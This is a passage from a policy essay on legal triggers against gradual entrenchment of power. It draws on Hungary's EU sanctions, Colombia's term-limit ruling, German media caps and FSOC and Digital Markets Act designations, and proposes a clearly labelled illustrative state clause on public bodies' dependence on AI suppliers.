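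The voting rules of Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union are much less suitable. Four-fifths of the other governments must agree that there is a clear risk of a serious breach of the EU's values, which in Hungary's case meant 21 out of 26. Before the EU can suspend any rights, the leaders of all the other member states must agree that the breach is serious and persistent. Poland's government, which had faced the same procedure since 2017, promised to block any sanctions against Hungary, and Hungary promised to do the same for Poland.

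The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018, citing corruption, judicial independence and media freedom. It never got past the first stage, as tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports. Other governments questioned Hungary at hearings but never voted on whether there was a clear risk. Party loyalty also slowed the EU's response. Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's centre-right group, until 2021, and the Hungarian social democrat Klára Dobrev accuses the EPP of looking away for more than ten years.

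Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, whose party, Tisza, belongs to the EPP, so the Article 7 procedure has outlasted the government it was meant to restrain. In November the EPP Group called for the Parliament to close the case (*End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*). Liberals were open to this, but social democrats, greens and the left wanted more reforms first, according to ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026). Closing the procedure takes a two-thirds majority in the Parliament. tportal expected a vote in December, while Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) had expected a final decision in early 2027.

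The high voting thresholds make sense because a simple majority of governments might otherwise take away a country's vote over policies they disliked. But since governments make the decision, any two that fear the procedure can protect each other.

### Withholding money

EU officials looked for a sanction that one ally of the targeted government could not block. According to the legal scholar Niels Kirst, the idea of linking the EU budget to the rule of law came from the Commission's justice department in 2017, when Article 7 was already proving ineffective. The result was *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020), usually called the conditionality regulation. It lets member governments suspend funds by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

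The regulation applies only when breaches of the rule of law affect the EU budget, or seriously risk doing so, in a sufficiently direct way. Halasz argues in *The Evolution of Fiscal Conditionality in EU Law* that its purpose is to protect the budget, not the rule of law in general. A government could lose money under the regulation for rigging public contracts, but probably not for taking over the country's television stations, unless it misspent EU funds in doing so. The drafters gave up much of Article 7's breadth to get a test that officials could show was met and governments could agree to apply, much as California's legislators did when they chose an event threshold.

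According to the European Ombudsman, EU governments first used the regulation in December 2022, when they suspended about €6.3 billion in EU funds for Hungary over problems with public contracts and the prosecution of corruption. Fidesz had been in power for more than twelve years by then. The suspension covered 55 percent of the money in three regional development programmes. The European Parliament (2026) argued that the suspension could have covered more and criticised the Commission for treating the regulation as a last resort.

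Orbán's government adopted some reforms, but not enough to end the suspension, and part of the money expired. According to Világgazdaság's *Eldőlt* (2026), Hungary permanently lost €1 billion at the end of 2024 and another €1 billion a year later. Much of the loss fell on people who would have used the railways and flood defences the money could have paid for.

Orbán also had ways to put pressure on the EU. In December 2023 the Commission released about €10.2 billion that it had withheld from Hungary under a different law. It did so the day before EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to block. The European Parliament sued the Commission. Wahl (2026), in *AG*, reports that in February 2026 an Advocate General, who gives the EU's top court independent but non-binding advice, proposed that the court annul the release. Orbán later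 described his strategy as answering blackmail with a veto. A government that votes on other important matters can trade its vote for leniency, so the regulation did not fully solve the problem it was designed to avoid.

Reform came quickly after the change of government. Magyar had campaigned on recovering the money, and in May 2026 he reached a deal with the Commission over €16.4 billion, about 13 percent of Hungary's annual budget according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026). Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026) reports that the Hungarian parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer, most about courts and corruption. In October the EU governments lifted the 2022 measures and released €4.2 billion, while the Commission was still deciding whether Hungary had qualified for another €10 billion in pandemic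 recovery money. The last €2.2 billion still depended on improvements in academic freedom, as Mediafax's *Consiliul UE a încheiat mecanismul de condiționalitate impus Ungariei* explains.

There is little sign that withholding EU money under the regulation made Orbán's government give up control. The evidence is better that it gave the next government a strong reason to reform quickly. Dobrev argues that Orbán could not have built his system without EU money, and that he lost soon after it stopped. But he lost more than three years after the suspension, and voters had other reasons to reject a government that had been in power for sixteen years.

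Orbán's allies accuse the EU of a double standard. Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő* (2026) reports a Polish conservative's complaint that the EU froze funds over similar measures in Poland but made an exception when Hungary's new Tisza government proposed a constitutional amendment to shorten the president's term. Tisza has a partisan ally in the EPP, so outsiders have reason to check whether the EU applies the same test to everyone. The complaint also reflects a real difficulty with reversing entrenchment, since a new government may have to remove officials whom the old one put in place to outlast it, and removing them can look much like the abuse it is meant to correct.

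### A third term for Colombia's president

Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed a president to seek a second term but stopped him from seeking a third. The 1991 constitution limited presidents to a single four-year term. Congress amended it in 2004 so that the popular president Álvaro Uribe could run again, and the court upheld the amendment in 2005 because it permitted only one additional term. Uribe won in 2006, and in 2009 Congress passed a law calling a referendum on whether a president could serve a third term.

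The court struck down the law in February 2010 by seven votes to two. It found serious irregularities, including spending on the signature campaign far above the legal limit. It also ruled that a third term would go beyond amending the constitution and replace one of its essential features, the balance of powers. Under the court's doctrine, Congress and the voters may amend the constitution but may not use the amendment procedure to replace it with a different one.

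The argument about balance relied on how long other officials serve. The 1991 constitution staggered many appointments so that no president could fill all the important posts. For example, a president can replace two of the central bank board's five full-time members every four years, so one president could choose four of them in two terms and all five in three. The president also nominates some constitutional judges and helps select other officials who are supposed to supervise the government.

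The judges considered what twelve years of appointments would do to the institutions as a whole. They could apply this structural test before any harm occurred, without finding that Uribe had abused his power or intended to. The test required judgment as well as arithmetic, because a president already gains a majority of those five seats in a second term, and the court had allowed that. It had to decide how much influence was too much, and another court might have stopped Uribe in 2005.

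Uribe accepted the decision and left office in August 2010. Five years later Congress restored the ban on re-election. The ruling worked partly because Uribe obeyed it, and partly because the court was still independent after his eight years in power.

### Germany's ceiling on opinion power

German law sets a numerical limit on private influence over public opinion. Under the State Media Treaty, an agreement among the sixteen German states, regulators presume that a company has "dominant opinion power" if its television channels average 30 percent of the audience over a year. The limit falls to 25 percent if the company also dominates a related media market. A company above the limit cannot buy more channels and may have to sell some or give airtime to independent producers. Regulators do not have to show that the company has distorted an election or told its viewers anything false.

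In its broadcasting judgments of the 1980s, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that legislators must act early to keep anyone from gaining dominant power over public opinion, because mistakes in this area are very hard to undo. Once a company shapes what most people see, it can also influence the politicians who would have to break it up.

The most important test came when the publisher Axel Springer tried to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1, which had about 22 percent of the audience, below the 25 percent threshold. The regulator converted the influence of Springer's newspapers, including the tabloid *Bild*, into an equivalent television share, arrived at a total of more than 40 percent, and blocked the deal in 2006. Springer abandoned the purchase. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court ruled the regulator's decision unlawful because the treaty did not allow it to depart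 so far from the television thresholds.

The case shows both the value and the weakness of a fixed limit. A company can easily work out whether it is below 30 percent of the television audience, but that figure covers only television, and influence from other sources was hard to count under the law. As viewers move online, a broadcaster's share also becomes a worse guide each year to who shapes opinion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their effects on elections but does not limit their audience share.

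Critics also complained that the states had chosen a limit high enough for the two largest private television groups to keep everything they owned. A legislature that wants to cap any one AI provider's share of government work faces a similar problem if it waits, because the largest provider will lobby for a limit just above its own share. If it acts before any company reaches the limit, no company has to give anything up, and a company will find it harder to argue that the limit targets it. But a limit set early is more likely to be wrong, so the legislature would also need a way to revise it.

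### How much has democracy declined?

Any law against gradual erosion needs a way to tell whether erosion is happening, and political scientists disagree about how to measure it. The best-known index comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Several thousand experts score countries on questions such as whether the government obeys court rulings, and a statistical model combines their answers and adjusts for how harsh or lenient each expert is. V-Dem's 2025 report counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic. It estimated that the level of democracy experienced by the average person had fallen to its 1985 level, while the average across countries, not weighted by population, had fallen only to its 1996 level.

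In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They looked at indicators that do not depend on expert opinion, such as how often governments lose elections, how large their majorities are and whether leaders evade term limits. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because news reports and other scholars were warning about backsliding. They accepted that governments might be undermining democracy in subtle ways that only an expert could recognize, but considered this unproven.

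V-Dem's researchers replied that election results are a poor measure of fairness, because a government can win by a large margin either by being popular or by silencing its opponents. They also reported finding little evidence that their experts had grown harsher over time. Kaufman (2025) describes scholars as still disagreeing about the extent of the democratic recession, and even about whether there is one.

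Hungary's election results show why an objective number can mislead.

| Election | Fidesz's share of the party-list vote | Fidesz's share of the seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% |

Between the 2010 and 2014 elections, Fidesz rewrote Hungary's electoral law. Its vote share then fell by eight points, but it kept its two-thirds majority. An analyst who looked only at votes would have concluded that the election was more competitive than the previous one, while one who looked only at seats would have seen almost no change. An expert could explain both figures by reading the new law, which is the advantage of an index like V-Dem's that relies on expert ratings.

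Hungary's 2026 election supports Little and Meng more than V-Dem. V-Dem had classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds elections without making them free and fair, since its 2020 report, but Orbán lost and handed over power. V-Dem's defenders could reply that a popular enough opposition can win an unfair election, and that sixteen years was a long time to wait. Both claims can be true, but the result suggests that experts' scores are more useful for detecting unfairness than for judging whether a government's hold on power is irreversible.

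This dispute is a reason not to attach penalties directly to either kind of measure in AI law. A government could dismiss a bad score from experts as prejudice, and it could arrange its affairs to satisfy a published statistic. Using either measure to open an inquiry would be easier to defend. Officials would still have to interpret what they found, because the Hungarian parliament changed its laws very quickly both when it dismantled checks after 2010 and when it restored them in 2026.

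### When the government is the one gaining power

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. That exclusion is weak against backsliding because a government with a legislative majority can make its plans lawful before it carries them out. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, Hungary followed proper parliamentary procedures when it passed the laws that consolidated Fidesz's power. A Hungarian AI law with the same exclusion would have covered a rogue company but not a government that used AI to do what its new laws allowed.

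Removing the exclusion would not settle who should enforce the law against the government. State legislatures have little power to regulate federal agencies. Congress could regulate them, and could refuse to fund systems that nobody outside the executive may inspect. But leaders' control of the legislature is one of the three mechanisms Haggard and Kaufman identify, so Congress might be least willing to act when the danger was greatest. Watchdogs inside the executive are also vulnerable. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse in federal agencies. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

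One alternative is to limit the share of supervisors a government may choose. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited politicians and other people close to the state to one-third of the seats on the boards that supervise ZDF, a national public broadcaster. They had held about 44 percent. The court did not require proof that they had changed a programme. A legislature could apply the same principle to a body that inspects the government's AI systems, but such a limit is easier to evade than one on audience share because an appointee can be loyal to a party without holding office.

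Timing also affects whether a government will accept a limit. Colombia adopted its rule on presidential terms eleven years before Uribe took office, so nobody could say it was aimed at him. But an early limit does not help if the government can replace the people who enforce it. El Salvador's constitution also barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. In May 2021, legislators allied with President Nayib Bukele replaced all five judges of the constitutional chamber. Four months later, the new judges ruled that he could run again, and he won in 2024.

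## Have triggers without an event worked, and how might one be drafted for AI?

Since 2015, several companies placed under a special regime have sued to challenge their designation. Unlike Bukele's allies, they could not replace the judges. In each case the regulator had designated the company before it caused any disaster, so the judgments show how well a trigger without an event stands up in court.

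### MetLife and the power that lapsed

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. By a two-thirds vote, FSOC can place a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company meets either of two standards. The distress standard is met if serious financial trouble at the company could threaten the stability of the US financial system. The activities standard is met if the company's size, concentration, connections or mix of business could threaten that stability, even if the company is healthy. The activities standard is therefore a structural trigger, a condition that depends on how a market or institution is arranged and not on any harm.

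FSOC designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, by nine votes to one, under the distress standard. MetLife had met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages of evidence. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

FSOC had broken its own published guidance. The guidance separated factors that show how far a company's troubles would spread, such as size and substitutability, from factors that show how likely the company is to get into trouble, such as heavy borrowing. When it designated MetLife, FSOC treated all of them as evidence of spread and did not assess how likely MetLife was to get into trouble. It also told the court that it had not changed its approach. Collyer ruled that an agency may change its interpretation only if it admits the change and gives reasons.

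The guidance also required damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy, but FSOC never estimated losses. It noted that investors held $30.6 billion of one kind of MetLife-backed security and "could sustain losses", but did not calculate how much. It also refused to deduct $48.7 billion of collateral from its totals. FSOC declined to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules that a designated insurer would have to follow, so nobody could have calculated the exact cost.

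Collyer remarked that FSOC's reasoning, which went no further than how connected MetLife was to other firms, would have fitted the activities standard, but FSOC had not relied on that standard. This makes the ruling weaker evidence against structural triggers, although FSOC's refusal to consider costs would probably have been a problem under either standard.

The government appealed the MetLife ruling. The law firm Dechert predicted in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* that a new administration would be in office before the appeal ended, and the Trump administration did drop it. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, FSOC has designated four nonbank financial companies, and none is still designated. GE Capital comes closest to a success, because General Electric sold most of the business and FSOC released what was left in June 2016. General Electric had other reasons to leave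 lending, but designation gave it one more.

FSOC has rewritten its guidance repeatedly since then. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would largely restore the 2019 version, which the Biden administration replaced in 2023. FSOC would first address risky activities across the industry and consider a single company only if that approach failed. It would have to compare costs with benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. Before designating a company, it would also tell the company what steps could remove the threat. FSOC was still working on the final text in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on it in September.

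### TikTok's claim to be a challenger

The European Commission has had more success with the Digital Markets Act, under which a company that exceeds certain thresholds for size and user numbers must prove that it is not a gatekeeper. In September 2023 it designated ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance was the only gatekeeper at the time that did not meet the EU turnover test, according to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*. It qualified on its worldwide market value instead. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the user threshold.

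ByteDance argued that it was challenging the entrenched companies and was not one of them. Meta and Google had copied TikTok's short videos with Reels and Shorts. Both had grown quickly, and many users and advertisers had left TikTok for rivals.

The EU General Court dismissed Bytedance's case in July 2024. Under *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), a company's position is "entrenched and durable" if rivals can contest it only to a limited degree and it stays stable over time. The position need not be unassailable or amount to dominance under competition law. The court accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had quickly consolidated its position, according to *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act* (Kroet, 2024).

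This test of entrenchment is more usable than Stead and Hobbs's because a regulator can apply it while competitors still have a chance. The Commission wrongly dismissed ByteDance's evidence about advertising as irrelevant, but the court still upheld the designation because the evidence was too weak to rebut the presumption. FSOC had no such presumption and had to prove every step itself.

ByteDance appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyers argued that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers, and the Commission replied that the law was meant to stop platforms before it was too late, according to Courthouse News. In October, an Advocate General advised the EU's top court to dismiss the appeal. Judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, but the court had not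 yet ruled.

### Disputes over counting

Several other European cases concerned how officials count users. The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and lets other shops sell on its website. In 2023 the Commission designated it as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, based on a count of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, in line with the other shops' share of sales. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all the users, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen the other shops' offers.

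A similar rule would help with AI developers, which often do not know who uses their models through resellers. If a developer had to count all of a reseller's customers as users of its models unless it could show otherwise, it would have a reason to find out who the users are.

A week later the Commission lost cases brought by Meta and TikTok over the yearly fee that large platforms pay for their own supervision. The fee depends partly on a platform's number of users, and the Commission had set out its method for counting them in the same decisions that fixed each company's fee. The court held that the Commission should have adopted the method as a general rule, under a procedure that lets the European Parliament and the member governments object. It annulled the decisions but kept the fees in place for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error.

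In June 2026 Meta won the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation, according to Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The General Court upheld the designation of Messenger but annulled that of Marketplace, Facebook's service for classified advertisements. Meta had changed Marketplace in 2023, and the Commission's way of identifying business users no longer fitted it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*. The ruling had little practical effect. Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger* reports that the Commission had already dropped Marketplace's designation in 2025, when the service fell below the user threshold.

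Judges in these cases never objected to a trigger merely because it applied before any harm. The regulators lost when they miscounted, used the wrong procedure or ignored their own guidance. But a designation that survives in court may not weaken the company's power. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025 for breaking the gatekeeper rules, yet most of the services it designated in 2023 are still among the largest of their kind.

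### Why most first alarms would be false

Suppose 1,000 public bodies in a state use AI, and 20 of them can no longer make decisions without their AI supplier. A regulator uses an indicator that catches 80 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other bodies.

- The indicator flags 16 of the 20 dependent bodies.
- It also flags 98 of the 980 bodies that are not dependent.
- The regulator therefore gets 114 alarms, of which 16 are right. That is about 14 percent.

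The indicator in this example is fairly accurate, but most of its alarms are false because dependence is rare. Even a small error rate among the many healthy bodies produces more alarms than the few real cases do. If better data halved the share of healthy bodies wrongly flagged, to 5 percent, only about a quarter of the alarms would be right.

The consequences of an alarm should therefore be mild at first. If a flagged body has to write a report that costs $20,000, the 98 false alarms cost about $2 million. If it has to replace its system for $5 million, the false alarms cost $490 million. A cheap first step is also easier to defend in court, because the kind of cost that FSOC refused to consider would be small.

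An independent review could then check the alarms. If reviewers confirm 90 percent of the true cases and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false ones, they will confirm about 14 dependent bodies and 5 others, so roughly three-quarters of their findings will be right. This works only if the reviewers look at different evidence, because using the same records as the indicator would lead them to repeat many of its mistakes. The process would also miss about 6 of the 20 dependent bodies, which is a reason to let reviewers open a case without an alarm.

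A legislature could also reduce false alarms by covering fewer bodies, such as only those that use AI to decide individual cases. If one in five of those bodies were dependent, about two-thirds of the same indicator's alarms would be correct.

Mild first steps are also risky, because a body might lose its last experienced staff while the regulator was still reading reports. The law could temporarily stop a body under review from dismissing those staff, which would do the body little harm if the alarm turned out to be false.

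### Staying just under the limit

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. In France, many labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just under that size. Similarly, a 2020 study by Federal Reserve researchers found that the largest US banks lowered their scores for systemic importance by reducing their derivatives in the last quarter of the year.

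Regulators have several ways to keep companies from escaping a rule by staying under its threshold. The Basel Committee proposed in 2024 that banks report averages over the year, so that a bank could not improve its score by shrinking for a few weeks. The Digital Markets Act prohibits companies from splitting up a service to stay below its thresholds. The European Commission can also designate a service that falls below them, as it did with the iPad's operating system in April 2024.

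Staying under the limit sometimes serves the law's purpose. If a supplier stops at 39 percent of a state's rulings because reviews begin at 40, the state still has other suppliers. Avoidance is a problem when it changes only the reported figures. For example, an agency might call a model's draft rulings "suggestions" and report that the model drafts nothing. An indicator would not detect this, but an inspector could slip wrong drafts into the pile to find out whether anyone was reading them.

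### Political misuse

Officials with discretion can designate an opponent or spare a friend. FSOC's record fits the second danger better. After the change of administration in 2017, it dropped the MetLife appeal and released AIG and Prudential, although the statute had not changed. This does not prove favouritism, because the new members may honestly have thought the designations were a mistake, and Collyer had given them grounds to think so. The 2026 proposal goes further, since FSOC would treat rules that hold back economic growth as a possible threat to financial stability, and could spend its time looking for such rules instead of the dangerous companies Congress created it to find.

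The closest AI example of the first danger is the US Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over contract terms. Whatever the legal merits, other suppliers could reasonably conclude that they might lose their other government customers if they refuse the department's terms. Hacker and colleagues also report that some legal scholars worry that vague tests in the EU AI Act could lead to politically influenced designations.

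Courts protect companies from unfair designation better than they protect the public from inaction. MetLife could sue because FSOC had designated it. If FSOC had done nothing, hardly anyone could have challenged it, since US courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An automatic first stage would help. If crossing a published threshold opened a review, officials could not block reviews of companies they favored or single out companies they disliked. They would still need discretion over remedies, but they would have to use it in public and after someone had gathered evidence.

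### Numbers that go out of date

Computing thresholds are the clearest example in AI law. Hacker and colleagues note that newer training methods and more efficient computing had cast doubt on the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations before officials had properly applied it. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. Training compute is therefore an unreliable guide even to a model's abilities.

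User numbers can go out of date even faster. ByteDance produced figures for TikTok's "registered" business users, but it had begun offering registration only in 2022, and only in some countries. The Commission instead counted all accounts whose users described themselves as businesses, and ByteDance did not dispute that method in court.

A legislature could define the trigger in general terms and let a regulator set the number. For instance, the statute could refer to a supplier that drafts "a large share" of a state's rulings, and the regulator could set the percentage every two years. The rulings on Meta's and TikTok's fees show that the regulator should set it through a public rule that applies to everyone. This approach would also give officials more discretion, which carries political risks. The legislature could limit those risks by capping how far the number may move, up or down, at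 each revision.

### One invented case over five years

The following example and its figures are invented. A state benefits agency starts using one company's model to draft its rulings. The number of caseworkers who can decide a claim by themselves falls from 200 to 10 by the fifth year. Each year an inspector puts 200 wrong drafts among the real ones, counts how many the staff stop, and makes sure none reaches a claimant. The agency keeps its old software in working order until the fourth year. In the fifth year, a faulty update stops payments to 90,000 people for three weeks.

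The table applies four triggers to these facts. The event trigger uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the control trigger uses the inspector's check.

| Year | Event: over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Indicator: supplier drafts over 40% of the state's rulings | Structural: one supplier and no working alternative | Control: staff stop fewer than half of the wrong drafts |
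|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No (5%) | No | No (180 stopped) |
| 2 | No | No (12%) | No | No (130 stopped) |
| 3 | No | No (20%) | No | Met (70 stopped) |
| 4 | No | No (35%) | Met | Met (30 stopped) |
| 5 | No | Met (55%) | Met | Met (10 stopped) |

The event trigger is not met, even in the fifth year. If the claimants normally receive $400 a week, the failure delays about $108 million in payments, far below the threshold. Even if more than 50 people became seriously ill after missing their payments, the trigger would still not be met, because the model would have done none of the things on California's list.

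The control trigger is met first here because the agency's staff stopped checking long before the supplier became dominant. If the supplier had instead won half the state's agencies in its first year, while their caseworkers still read every draft, the indicator would be met at once and the control trigger might never be. The structural trigger is the easiest to check, but an agency could satisfy it on paper by keeping old software that nobody knew how to run.

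The control trigger also works only if someone runs the test. Without it, nobody would have noticed anything in the third year. An inspector could not plant errors in 1,000 public agencies every year, but each agency might run the test itself and report the result, with the inspector repeating it at a few agencies chosen at random.

### A sample clause

The clause below is also an illustration. It is written for a US state, and no legislature has proposed it.

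1. A public body that uses an AI system to draft or make decisions about individuals shall report each year what share of its rulings the system drafts, how many of its staff can decide cases without the system, how many planted errors they stopped, and how long the body would need to replace the system.
2. The inspector shall review a public body if its staff stop fewer than half of the planted errors, if it has no working alternative to the system, or if its supplier drafts more than 40 percent of the state's rulings. The inspector may also open a review for published reasons. The review shall last no more than six months, and until it ends the body shall not dismiss staff who can decide cases without the system.
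3. If the inspector finds that officials cannot overrule the system or replace it in time, the inspector may order the body to train staff or test a second supplier. If the body has not corrected the problem after a year, the inspector may order it to return a set share of cases to human officials. Every order shall include an estimate of its costs and benefits.
4. If a court or tribunal finds that a method of deciding cases is unlawful, the body shall, within 60 days, either appeal or stop using the method for everyone.
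5. The body or its supplier may appeal to a court against any order. An order to train staff shall remain in force during the appeal, and other orders shall wait for the court's decision.
6. An order shall expire after three years unless a new review supports it. The 40 percent figure shall expire after six years unless the legislature renews it. The duty to report shall not expire.

In the invented case, the review would begin in the third year, while the agency still had experienced caseworkers who could train others. If the law relied on the indicator alone, the review would begin in the fifth year, when ten of them were left and payments had already been interrupted.

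Several parts of the clause address problems that arose elsewhere. The estimate of costs and benefits is there to meet Collyer's objection to FSOC. Orders expire because a service can change, as Marketplace did, and because a new inspector should have to re-examine the evidence before keeping an old order. The duty to report does not expire, because a government that disliked the reviews could otherwise wait for the whole system to lapse, and without reports nobody could show that the system was needed.

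The fourth paragraph is meant for cases like Robodebt, in which officials keep full control of a system and use it unlawfully. In 2017, after Carney's first decision against income averaging, it would have required the Australian government to defend the method on appeal or stop using it. A mistaken tribunal decision could also force a lawful programme to stop, but only if the government chose not to appeal.

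The remedies have drawbacks too. The legal scholars Curl and Rozenshtein point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that decentralizing the AI industry may make enforcement harder. A second supplier would reduce the agency's dependence on the first, but the inspector would have to examine another system, and the two systems might give different answers to claimants in the same circumstances. Returning cases to human officials would slow payments until the agency had trained enough of them.

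The choice of inspector matters as much as the wording. If the governor could appoint and dismiss the inspector at will, the governor could use the second and third paragraphs against an agency whose director had become inconvenient, or spare an agency that served the governor's interests. The legislature could give the inspector a fixed term and limit the governor's allies to a minority of the appointing panel, much as a German court limited politicians' seats on the ZDF boards. The panel might still choose someone loyal to the governor, so the clause also relies on the published reports, which journalists and opposition legislators could compare with the inspector's actions.
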